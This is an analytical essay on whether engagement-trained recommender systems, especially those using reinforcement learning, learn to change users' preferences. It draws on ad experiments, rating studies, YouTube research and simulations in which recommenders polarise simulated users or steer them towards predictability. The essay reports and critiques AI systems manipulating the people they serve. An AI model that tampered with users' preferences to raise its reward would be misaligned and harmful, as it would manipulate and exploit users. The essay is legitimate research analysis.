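In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranks them. In each case people's readiness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. A full study usually took about three months. According to the abstract, whether people's readiness to click rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. In response to the results, Google halved the number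 of ads in its mobile search over two years, and it says that this was good for business.

This is strong evidence that what a system shows people can change how readily they click later, even when they all face the same system. It also supports the idea that a company can profit from such changes. It is weaker evidence of changed preferences, because people's clicking can change without any change in how they feel about the products advertised. Someone who has clicked on twenty useful ads has learned that Google's ads are often useful, and someone who no longer looks at the top of the page has formed a habit.

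The results also don't support Russell's pessimistic prediction. In this case, better ads made people more willing to click later and worse ads made them less willing, so a company that counted later clicks had a reason to treat its users better. Extreme posts could be like the bad ads, which people click once and regret, or like the first chess video, which leaves them wanting more. We can't tell which from experiments on advertising, but we shouldn't assume that counting later engagement always favours extreme content.

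### Ratings that follow the prediction

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) did claim to have found changes in preferences. Their journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, reports three laboratory studies in which people rated a television episode or a joke after a computer showed them a rating for it. The numbers here are from an earlier workshop paper on the same studies, published in the proceedings *Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, eds., 2011).

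In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers showed most of them a made-up recommendation of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five. Those who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low number before watching gave it 2.78. People who saw no number gave it 3.22.

In the second study, a real recommender picked a show that each of 197 people hadn't seen and predicted their rating. Each person then saw the prediction either unchanged, raised by 1.5 stars, or lowered by 1.5 stars. Relative to the original prediction, people who saw a raised prediction rated their show about half a star higher than people who saw a lowered one. In the third study, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings rose by 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added to the displayed prediction.

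These effects are large, but they may not mean that people's enjoyment changed. In the first study, some people saw the made-up number only after the episode had finished, and it affected their ratings about as much as when people saw it beforehand. It couldn't have changed how funny the episode was while they were watching, so the researchers concluded that the effect happens when people work out what rating to give. The number also had no clear effect when the researchers described the recommender as still in testing. People seem to have treated the prediction as evidence of how good the episode was, and paid less attention to it when the evidence looked poor.

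That is a change in what people report. Russell's argument needs a change in preference, which would show up in what they choose next. It would be much better evidence if people who saw 4.5 stars went on to watch more episodes than people who saw 1.5, with both groups choosing from the same menu without ratings. The three studies ended once people had given their ratings, so they didn't measure later choices.

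They do show how users can appear more predictable than they are. Suppose a recommender predicts four stars for a film that someone would otherwise have given three. If its unintentional errors affect people as the deliberate ones did with jokes, that person will now give the film 3.35. The recommender's measured error will be 0.65 instead of 1, making it look about a third more accurate than it is. The company may then train the next version on these ratings, and Adomavicius and colleagues wonder whether two people who give a film the same rating have the same tastes if they saw different predictions.

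This applies to ratings, but most feeds now learn mainly from clicks, watch time and replies. Recommendations may sway those in the same way, depending on what the user sees. X's feed, for example, doesn't show users its prediction that they will reply.

### Political opinions

Russell was worried about politics, where the experiments mostly measure people's opinions rather than their preferences over content. Either can change without the other. A person can come to oppose a tax without wanting to read more about it, or become addicted to arguments about the tax without changing their mind. An experiment that finds no change in opinions therefore doesn't rule out a change in people's taste in videos, and a change in opinions doesn't necessarily lead to more clicks.

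For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built an imitation of YouTube and altered its recommendations to create the conditions critics warn about, such as feeds that serve one side of an argument. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues detected no polarising effect from more partisan recommendations.

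This experiment is decent evidence against the idea that an evening of partisan YouTube videos turns people into extremists. The researchers controlled the recommendations, which outsiders usually can't do, and assigned them at random. So differences in outlook between people who seek out partisan videos and people who don't can't explain the result. But 23 minutes is a very short time to change anyone's mind about politics.

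By contrast, the study of X users that *Nature Asia* announced suggests that the "For You" feed may change political opinions. The two results are compatible because the X users saw the real feed, while Liu and colleagues tested an imitation in a single session.

A change of opinion on X would be good evidence that feeds have political effects, but weaker evidence for premise 2 of Russell's argument. Suppose the ranked feed shows someone a report that a senator took bribes, which they would have missed in chronological order, and they stop supporting the senator. Their opinion has changed because of new information, true or false, while their preference for honest senators has stayed the same. To find out whether the feed had changed what people want to read, researchers would have to put both groups on the same feed afterwards and compare what they click on, as Google did with its ads.

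The six-week experiment that hid toxic posts comes closer to measuring what people want, because it counted engagement. The effect of hiding the posts stayed roughly stable. But the posts remained hidden until the end, so the experiment didn't test whether people would click on fewer of them once the posts returned.

### What short experiments can miss

When an experiment finds no effect, it matters how small an effect it could have detected. Suppose researchers divide 9,000 people evenly into two groups and compare their average opinions. They will usually detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations or more. If they instead split the same people evenly among four separate experiments, each will usually detect a difference only if it is about 0.12 or more. Smaller differences will probably look like chance variation.

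A very small effect can add up if people get it every day. Imagine that each evening's videos move a viewer's opinions by 0.01 standard deviations, and that a fraction *f* of the accumulated change wears off each day. The total settles where the daily gain equals the daily loss, at

0.01 / *f*

Suppose, for illustration, that recommendations shift a preference by 0.01 each day. If half the accumulated change wears off each day, it never exceeds 0.02, which is too small to worry about. If 5% wears off each day, it reaches 0.2, which is a substantial shift across a population. An experiment lasting one evening would give the same result in both cases. Liu and colleagues' finding therefore shows that the daily effect is not large, but it doesn't show how quickly the effect fades, which matters just as much.

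Effects can also fade or grow during an experiment. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, describes how people may use a feature heavily because it is new and then lose interest, or may use it more as they get used to it. A test that ends too soon overstates the effect in the first case and understates it in the second. If readiness to click follows a curve like the one Google found, and half of the eventual change takes thirty days, a week-long test will detect only about 15% of it. After the sleep campaign, people spent extra time on the Chinese video app, but that increase disappeared within two months, so a lasting effect won't necessarily keep growing.

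Averages can hide large effects on a few people. If the videos move one viewer in a hundred by a full standard deviation and don't affect the rest, the average moves by 0.01 standard deviations. In an experiment with 4,500 treated people, about 45 would have changed a great deal, but researchers would probably detect no effect. One in a hundred of the Chinese app's 400 million daily users is four million people. Researchers can look for such effects by comparing the most extreme members of each group instead of the averages, or by recruiting people who seem likely to be susceptible, which requires identifying them beforehand.

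Effects that reach everybody are the hardest to detect, because an experiment measures the difference between the treated and control groups, and that difference is zero if both change by the same amount. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the treated users' responses helped train a recommender that the control group also used. They think this made their estimates too low, though probably not by much, since only a tenth of users were treated. Hohnhold and colleagues add that randomly dividing users can't capture how advertisers and publishers react. Similarly, if politicians learn to write angrier posts because ranked feeds reward anger, people in the control group will read those posts too, so no experiment that compares users within one country at one time would detect the effect.

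A company's training process can detect smaller effects than researchers can, because an average over 400 million users is about 200 times more precise than one over 9,000. A preference effect could be much too small for Liu and colleagues to find and still be large enough for a recommender to exploit, if its training counted the later clicks. Their experiment would have missed such a small effect, but that is no evidence that one exists.

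### Are people with extreme views easier to predict?

Premise 3 of Russell's argument is that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. Without it, there is no particular reason to expect a recommender to push people towards the extremes rather than in any other direction. In the passage that zdgroff quoted, Russell states the premise as a fact without offering data, and nobody in the discussion that followed produced any.

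It sounds plausible that recommendations change what people want. Someone who watches only one party's news is easy to predict, and a recommender can reliably get clicks from them by showing that party's news and little else.

However, a political moderate may love football and ignore tennis. The recommender can then do just as well by showing football, since any strong interest makes clicks easier to predict. So premise 3 has to mean more than that partisans are easier to predict than people with no strong political views. Either partisans' clicks have to be more concentrated than those of football fans and amateur astronomers, or it has to be easier to turn someone into a partisan than into an astronomer.

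Politics may also be too small a part of most people's feeds for this to matter much. In the control group of the Chinese experiment, civic news and current affairs made up about 6.8% of the videos that people watched. If extreme views led a user to watch 50% more of these videos and the same number of others, the total would rise by 3.4%, which would be worth having if it had no downside. But "civic news" on a Chinese app is a poor proxy for American party politics, and someone who becomes obsessed may watch far more than 50% extra. Or they may watch fewer videos about other subjects, such as football, in which case the total would hardly change.

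A company that runs a feed could test premise 3 quite easily by asking a sample of users about their politics and checking how well its model predicts their next hundred clicks. It would have to compare people who have used the service about equally, because people with strong views may spend more time on it, which would give the model more data about them. It would also have to compare people with similar click rates, since people who rarely click are easy to predict whatever their politics.

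Even then, the result would only be a correlation, and Russell's argument depends on the claim that making people more extreme causes them to be more predictable. People with a lot of spare time might tend both to develop extreme views and to click on the same few channels every day. If so, making a busy moderate more extreme might not make her more predictable.

zdgroff proposed an experiment that would test it. One group would use a recommender and another would not, and then both would go into the same environment, where the researchers would check whether the first group had become more predictable. He suspected that it would find nothing, and that a null result would be interesting only if the researchers had one of the real algorithms and data on the scale it normally works with. He also noted that the experiment can't separate preferences from information.

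His design closely resembles the one Google had already used to measure readiness to click on ads. To adapt it, a platform could randomly give some users more extreme posts for three months, then put everyone back on the same feed. It would train a new model on each group, using equal amounts of data, and compare how well the two models predict new clicks. It would also count the clicks, because users could have become more predictable by losing interest.

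## Training recommenders for long-term engagement

Russell's claim is strongest for recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, because the carry-over term lets them credit a recommendation with what people do later. Researchers have found that learning systems will change simulated users' tastes to get more clicks, at least when the simulation is built so that this works. Companies have also used reinforcement learning in real recommenders, but most of their published experiments didn't test whether it changed users' tastes.

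### Treating a user as a series of states

To apply reinforcement learning, engineers describe a service as a Markov decision process. The system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the previous state and the action. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process*, give a typical version. Most of them work for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In their set-up:

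- The state is a numerical summary of the user's profile and history on the service.
- The action is a list of six items.
- The reward is a number calculated from the user's immediate response to the list.
- The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

The system also learns a value function *V*(*s*), which estimates the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come from a user in state *s*. After each recommendation, training moves this estimate towards the reward that just arrived plus γ times the estimate for the user's next state, *s*′. One common method then makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to its advantage:

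Advantage = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the system predicts ten more clicks from a user. It shows a post that the user ignores, but the post changes the user in a way that raises the prediction to 10.5. The advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 10.5 − 10, or about 0.4. If the user ignores a post that changes nothing, the advantage is −0.1. Training will favour the post that changed the user, though it got no click.

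This partly answers zdgroff's worry that any gain from changing someone's preferences would be too small to distinguish from noise. The system can estimate how a post affects clicks months later by combining short observations of many people, so it doesn't need to follow any one person for that long.

However, the state has to include information that shows the user has changed, and the estimates of its value can be wrong. If an older recommender showed political posts mainly to people who click a lot, a history full of political posts will be given a high value. Training may then favour showing political posts to everyone else, even though the posts don't make people click more, until newer data correct the estimate.

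### A recommender that polarises its users

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans tested Russell's idea in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They point out that two users with the same click history can respond differently to the next recommendation. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click. Their model therefore includes a hidden variable for the user's opinions. This variable affects what the user clicks, and recommendations can change it.

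In one simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The hidden variable is the user's probability of clicking on posts from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. A "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing posts. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist starts at 40% for centrist posts and 20% for each of the others. The recommender sees only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked on.

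Users change according to one rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on *left-wing* posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to the other side's content can make people more partisan. But they also had to assume that more partisan people click more on their own side's posts and no less on other kinds, which is why the recommender can get more clicks by polarising users.

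They trained the recommender by Q-learning with γ = 0.999, so a click on the last post counts for 97% as much as a click on the first. Then they ran 10,000 test sessions with each user. For left-wing users, the recommender mostly did this:

1. In the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the user's responses revealed their politics.
2. In the second quarter, it showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on.
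3. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often than before.

It did the opposite with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it couldn't change. The same three phases appeared with more extreme left- and right-wing users who weren't included in the recommender's training.

Immediate clicks can't explain the right-wing posts in the second quarter, since the strong left user is four times as likely to click on a left-wing post as on a right-wing one at the start. The recommender had also mostly worked out users' politics already, so it had little need to show them right-wing posts for that purpose.

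Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make had recommendations never affected preferences. This is very close to the counterfactual test. Training a second recommender on users whose preferences never change would have applied the definition directly, but they don't report doing this. The centrist was the only user on whom the strategy couldn't work, and the recommender didn't use it on that user, which partly substitutes for the missing comparison.

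How many extra clicks polarising a user brings depends on the random factor, and the paper specifies only that it averages more than 1. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's click rate on left-wing posts by a tenth. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would then get about 18 clicks on average, compared with 12 for 30 left-wing posts. But if each right-wing post raised the rate by less than about 2.6%, showing even one would lose clicks, because the 29 later posts wouldn't make up for it. Over 3,000 posts, a permanent rise of only 0.025% would be enough, provided that training could detect so small an effect.

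They also compared their recommender with a crude baseline, which picks sources at random for ten posts and then sticks to whichever has had the highest click rate. The baseline earned similar rewards. However, its random posts will include a few from the opposing side, so it also polarises people by accident and earns more as a result. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the recommender gained by polarising people. A fairer comparison would be with a recommender that shows left-wing users only left-wing posts once it has identified them.

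Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with an older form of Q-learning that doesn't use a neural network, because it provably converges on the best policy. Companies mostly use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that with deep Q-learning, the recommender might have settled on a harmless policy even though a manipulative one would have earned more. Their choice of method therefore left out one of the main reasons a real system might not manipulate its users. Their result shows what the best policy is in this small world, but tells us much less about whether a company's training would find it in a large one.

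This recommender counts against zdgroff's suggestion that only a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people for gain. It had only six counts and a long horizon, with no concept of left and right and no model of opinions.

### Steering users towards predictability

Russell co-wrote a 2022 paper on the subject with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their simulation, items and preferences are both directions on a circle, measured in degrees. An item gets the most engagement from a user whose preference points the same way, and negative engagement from one whose preference points the opposite way. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user has to choose one. Users tend to choose items that suit them, but with some randomness.

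The amount of randomness in a user's choices depends on where on the circle their preference lies. It is lowest at 270°, with a weaker low point at 80°. Users at these points choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation this way to create an incentive to make users more predictable, which amounts to building in Russell's premises 3 and 4.

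Premise 2 comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. After each step, users guess what the feed will offer, giving too much weight to whatever is most common in it now. Their preferences then shift towards ones that the feed they expect would satisfy, though they still value what they already like. So a recommender can change people's preferences by changing what they expect to see.

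Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement (γ = 0) and another to maximize long-term engagement (γ = 0.99), using the same algorithm and the same simulated users, whose preferences all started near 130°. Both recommenders pushed preferences towards the same spot, but the long-term one pushed more strongly. When a recommender offered items at random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other low point.

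The comparison between the long-horizon and myopic recommenders is cleaner than the one with the crude baseline, because γ was the only intended difference. The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement (7.49 against 5.71 per user). It probably could not have done so without changing users' preferences, because the items users chose would have produced almost no engagement under their initial preferences.

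Carroll and colleagues used this idea to judge recommenders. They scored the items people chose by three sets of preferences: those people had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. They call changes that stay close to the last two sets "safe shifts". Such changes aren't necessarily good for people, but they seem unlikely to be very bad. They also trained another recommender to maximise the sum of all three scores, which in effect penalises it for moving people's preferences away from the safe shifts.

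| Engagement, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

By the sum of the three scores, the long-horizon recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than the one with the penalty. These percentages depend on giving the scores equal weight, so they don't measure how much harm anyone suffered. They also leave out the company's loss of engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised recommender's engagement as slightly lower, but it was 30% below that of the long-horizon recommender without the penalty.

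A company can't observe people's preferences, so it would have to infer them from what people choose. To show how, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network estimates a user's current preferences from what the user has seen and chosen so far, then uses that estimate to predict the next choice. A company could use such a network to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before any real person uses it. In the simulation, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

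The network's estimates were less accurate for the recommenders that change people most. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised long-horizon recommender on the network's simulated users, the network estimated its total score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The network still ranked the two correctly, but a company relying on it would have underestimated the problem. This isn't surprising, since the unpenalised recommender moves people towards preferences that are rare in the data. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which will be much harder to get right for real people.

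The penalty also has a drawback for users, because it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones. A user who is glad their feed introduced them to woodworking may have moved as far from their initial preferences as one whose feed made them obsessed with conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept this and describe their approach as deliberately cautious.

### Different assumptions, different recommenders

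The programmers built both simulations so that recommendations change users and some changes increase engagement, so neither simulation can show whether real recommendations do this, or how much. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change users, and that not every real setting will have this property. The simulations do show that premise 5 of Russell's argument is possible. If the horizon is long and changing users can increase engagement, a recommender can learn how to change them through ordinary training, without anyone making that a goal.

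A third simulation shows how easily the outcome changes. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by the work of Kasirzadeh and Evans, places users on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and sorts posts into seven categories, from far left to far right. Users move towards posts that are close to their beliefs and away from distant ones. Users who get too many posts they don't click on may leave the service, in which case the recommender loses a point and any later clicks.

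Sparr trained a deep Q-learning recommender that earned a point for each click on any kind of post. It could have made users more extreme, but on average it didn't recommend far-left or far-right posts to anyone. Left-wing users ended up mostly around −0.5 and right-wing users around 0.25, close to where these groups had been concentrated at the start. The average distance between users grew, so in one sense they became more polarised, but fewer of them held extreme views.

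By contrast, a recommender rewarded only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, and trained for much longer, moved most users to about −0.8 or 0.8. It often began with milder posts, which increased users' engagement with the service and so made their beliefs easier to shift. Nearly half of the centrists left before it could convert them.

| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
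| Random posts | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule: try each kind, then show the favourite | 61% | 20% |
| Trained on all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Trained on clicks on extreme posts | 59% | 18% |

It was possible to make most people extreme, but doing so brought no extra clicks. This is probably because the chance of a click in this simulation depends on the distance between the post and the user's beliefs, not on how extreme either is, so a moderate reading moderate posts clicks as often as an extremist reading extreme ones. Premise 2 therefore holds but premise 3 doesn't, and training on clicks doesn't particularly favour making people more extreme.

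Sparr's users are simulated, like the others, and the click rates of the three non-random recommenders are too close together for their order to mean much. But the contrast with Kasirzadeh and Evans's result suggests that Russell's conclusion depends heavily on premise 3, for which there is hardly any evidence. It also matters whether users can leave. In the other two simulations they can't, so a recommender that shows left-wing users a run of right-wing posts loses only the clicks it would have got from other posts, whereas a real person might close the app.

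### What YouTube tested

The best-documented use of reinforcement learning in a large recommender is at YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that picks videos from a catalogue of millions and is trained with the policy gradient explained earlier. It was one of many candidate generators, systems that each produce a shortlist of videos. A separate model then ranked the shortlisted videos to determine which ones people saw.

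The reward for a video depended on what the user did with it, and was zero if the user didn't click on it. Training added the user's later rewards over a period of 4 to 10 hours to this reward. A video watched at eight in the evening could therefore get credit for what the user watched at eleven, but not for what they watched the following evening.

Four to ten hours is long enough to reward a video that puts people in the mood for more, but very short for a change of taste that takes weeks to increase engagement. In the earlier example of ten extra clicks spread over 10,000 recommendations, training would count only a tenth of a click if the person sees 100 recommendations in an evening.

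Most of the paper is about a different problem, which is that the model had to learn from records of what people did with videos chosen by older systems. Chen and colleagues show that, without a correction, such a model ends up recommending each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the older systems showed it. Suppose that people click on 8% of extreme posts and 10% of mild ones, and that the old system showed extreme posts 80% of the time. The new model will show them 76% of the time. If engineers kept retraining on the last model's data, mild posts would take seven rounds to become more common. Extreme posts would fill such a feed because the previous system favored them, not because people's preferences had changed or because extreme posts drew more immediate clicks.

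The correction gives more weight to records of videos that the new model would choose more often than the old systems did. A further correction allows for the fact that people see many recommendations at once, so the model needs a good set of videos and not just one favourite. YouTube tested these changes one after another on real users:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some partly random recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
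| Correcting for the older systems' choices | no clear change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for showing many videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

These gains were measured against different versions of the system, since each successful change became part of the baseline for the next test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore warns against adding them up, and notes that they come from tests of single components, not from replacing YouTube's whole recommender.

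More importantly, both versions in every test used the same reward, counted over the same 4 to 10 hours. The gains therefore can't have come from introducing a long horizon, and they aren't evidence of whether YouTube benefited from changing its users. To measure the horizon's effect, YouTube would have had to compare this model with an identical one that counted only immediate rewards. Even then, any difference could have come from planning an evening's recommendations better, without changing users' preferences.

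A technical shortcut made it even harder for the model to learn a strategy like the polarising one. To reduce noise, Chen and colleagues corrected for the choice of the current video but not for the choices that followed. So a video gets credit for what people watched afterwards under the older systems. If those systems wouldn't have exploited a change in someone's tastes, causing that change appears to have no benefit. The same obstacle arose in case B when the policy never showed extreme items to people who had come to like them. The benefit might gradually become visible as new models collect new data.

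Another problem is that the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. Chen and colleagues got around this by assuming that people interact with at most one video from each list and that the other videos don't affect the value of the one they choose. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie et al., 2019), co-written by several people who worked at YouTube, proposed its own way of breaking up the problem, called SlateQ.

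These systems date from 2018 and 2019, and YouTube has presumably changed its recommender many times since. They are evidence that a major platform has trained part of its recommender on later engagement, but they don't show whether it still does, or over what time horizon.

### Facebook and newer systems

Kasirzadeh and Evans also say that Facebook has begun to use reinforcement learning. They cite a 2018 paper on Horizon, its reinforcement learning software, and a 2020 paper on controlling how often it delivers things to users. This fits the notification system that worried Flodorner, though it is unclear whether that system needed any foresight to perform as well as it did.

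Notifications are also an awkward test of Russell's claim. A system that decides when to interrupt people could well learn to get them into the habit of checking the app. That habit would be a lasting change that raises later engagement, and users might have good reason to object to it. But it isn't a preference for one kind of content over another, and a rule about how often to notify someone needn't favour extreme posts.

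According to Carroll and colleagues, work on reinforcement learning by YouTube, Meta and others has significantly improved performance in real-world use. Companies are therefore more likely to keep using it, but the gains don't necessarily come from changes in users. Replacing a supervised model with reinforcement learning usually changes several things at once, including what counts as a reward and how much the system experiments.

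More recent work has the same limitation. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, a 2026 workshop paper, builds on the same policy-gradient method as YouTube's model. It corrects for the older systems' choices over several steps, whereas Chen and colleagues corrected for only one. In principle, this makes it easier for training to find strategies that work only if later recommendations follow them up. But the method counts nothing that happens after the session ends.

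Wang and colleagues at Kuaishou treat each user as if they never stopped watching, ignoring that people leave and come back. This simplification is why their sum of rewards is infinite, though an infinite sum sounds like exactly what Russell feared. They tested their method on simulated users built from public datasets, so its advantage over other methods isn't evidence about what happens to people on Kuaishou's app.

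The horizon of the 2023 audio recommendation method described earlier could matter more, because it covers a user's whole remaining time on the service. A slow change in taste would count in full, and so would finding a weekly podcast that suits the user's existing tastes.

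## Selection by experiments, tuning and retraining

A company can select for long-term effects without using reinforcement learning. It can train several models on immediate clicks alone, test each on real users, and keep whichever does best. If the test lasts long enough for users to change, part of the winner's lead may come from that change, even though no gradient step credited any recommendation with a later click. Training each model is the inner loop, and choosing among the trained models is the outer loop.

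### Copying the winners

Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop can undo the effect of myopic training. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and pauses after every interval of *T* steps to do the following:

1. It scores each learner.
2. It overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%.
3. It makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as how far each training step moves the parameters.

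Unlike ordinary tuning, which only adjusts settings, population-based training also copies what the best-performing models have learned, so it can directly spread behavior whose benefits come later.

In the earlier test with two numbers to predict, guessing 0.6 for one makes the other exactly zero at the next step, but it adds 0.36 to the current squared error, so gradient descent avoids it. But the outer loop scores a learner on its error at the last step of the interval, which also reflects the effect of its previous guess. If the other number's usual variance is more than 0.36, a learner that guesses 0.6 has a lower error at that step, on average, than one that doesn't.

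The other test is the prisoner's dilemma in which a player faces its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives a higher reward at any single step. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0, so after ten steps the outer loop will copy the cooperator.

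Learners that almost always passed these tests under plain gradient training often failed them under population-based training with a large population. Shorter intervals made failure more likely. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Learners failed even when the interval was a single step, which is surprising because the outer loop's horizon is then no longer than the learners' own. An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows how this can happen. Five learners cooperate until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, the best score, so the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. At the next step the new defector earns 0.5, but the original one earns −0.5 because of its own earlier defection. One step later, both earn −0.5. The three cooperators still earn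 0, and within a few steps copies of them have replaced both defectors. Each score depends partly on what the learner did before, so the outer loop rewards past cooperation even though its horizon is only one step.

To separate this from the effect of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop, which used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

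They also tried a remedy called context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its score relative to the others. This reduced failures almost to the level of plain training, although ten learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

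### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

1. The program picks a user, favouring types that are loyal to the service.
2. A small neural network, which learns only to predict what the user will click, chooses an article for the top of the page.
3. The user clicks on an article that suits their interests.
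4. That type of user becomes more interested in the kind of article at the top. Their loyalty rises or falls depending on how interested they were in it.

Every recommender in this experiment changes its users, and Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop makes the changes larger. They ran twenty learners at a time, with and without population-based training, which here copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. With population-based training, learners became accurate sooner, users' interests and the mix of user types shifted faster, and interests ended up further from where they had started. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

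More accurate learners might cause more change even without the outer loop, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, learners with the outer loop shifted their users less than those without it. Above 60% they shifted them more, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect. The comparison is imperfect because it averages over all time steps, and changes in users build up over time. A learner that becomes accurate early will spend longer at high accuracy, with users who have been changing all along.

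The result also depended on the types of user being about equally common at the start, and on loyalty changing faster than interests. In the main runs, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests, though Krueger and colleagues say that the two aren't directly comparable. So the outer loop increased the shift in a world where people come and go more readily than their tastes change, whereas Russell was worried about changing tastes.

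Context swapping didn't work in the feed. The copies of the simulated world diverge, so each swap gives a learner an audience that other learners have shaped and that may need different recommendations. Swapping mainly made plain learners worse at predicting clicks, and it had no significant effect on how far users shifted under population-based training.

### Mistaking changed users for better items

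Training can also favour an action with delayed benefits when neither loop looks ahead, as in the Q-learning runs described earlier. In a larger set of runs, ten of thirty learners kept cooperating, and in longer runs the cooperation lasted for 50,000 steps. In the runs that failed the test, the learner's estimates for the two moves stayed close, at about −0.07. This is probably because whenever defecting had the higher estimate, the learner switched to it, gained half a point once, and then lost half a point per step until cooperating had the higher estimate again.

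This result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues had to start each learner with a made-up memory of having defected twice in a row and lost half a point. Without that kind of start, the learners always ended up defecting.

A recommender that can't tell which of its users have changed could make the same mistake without any special start. In case B, new users clicked on the extreme item 8% of the time and changed users 20%, while everyone clicked on the mild item 10% of the time. Such a recommender learns a single click rate for the extreme item. With a fraction *c* of changed users, that rate is

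0.08(1 − *c*) + 0.20*c* = 0.08 + 0.12*c*

The extreme item's pooled click rate is higher than 10% once *c* is more than one sixth. When a fifth of users have changed, the pooled rate is 10.4%, and the recommender shows everyone the extreme item. New users click on it less than they would have clicked on the mild one, and then they change too. The next batch of data contains more changed users, so the extreme item's lead grows.

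Changed users need to account for only a sixth of the records in which someone saw an extreme item, not a sixth of all users. Suppose 5% of users have changed, and they see extreme items ten times as often as other users because they follow accounts that post such items. They then account for about a third of those records, and the pooled click rate is 12.1%.

By the counterfactual test, training isn't selecting for the change in preferences, because it would still choose the extreme item if we froze everyone's preferences at the start of the latest round. Yet it chooses that item only because earlier rounds changed people's preferences. To an observer, this would look much like Russell's mechanism, since new users see something they click on less and then come to click on it more. But the fix is different, because a recommender that could tell changed users from new ones would stop showing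 extreme items to new users, whereas a long-horizon recommender with the same ability might get better at choosing whom to change.

### How companies choose between feeds

Platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day, according to slides by Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. These tests are the outer loops that matter most in practice. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop at which people from seven platforms compared notes on how they rank content. They describe several levels of objective, with different horizons:

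- The ranking formula uses predictions of what a user will do with an item, such as click on it.
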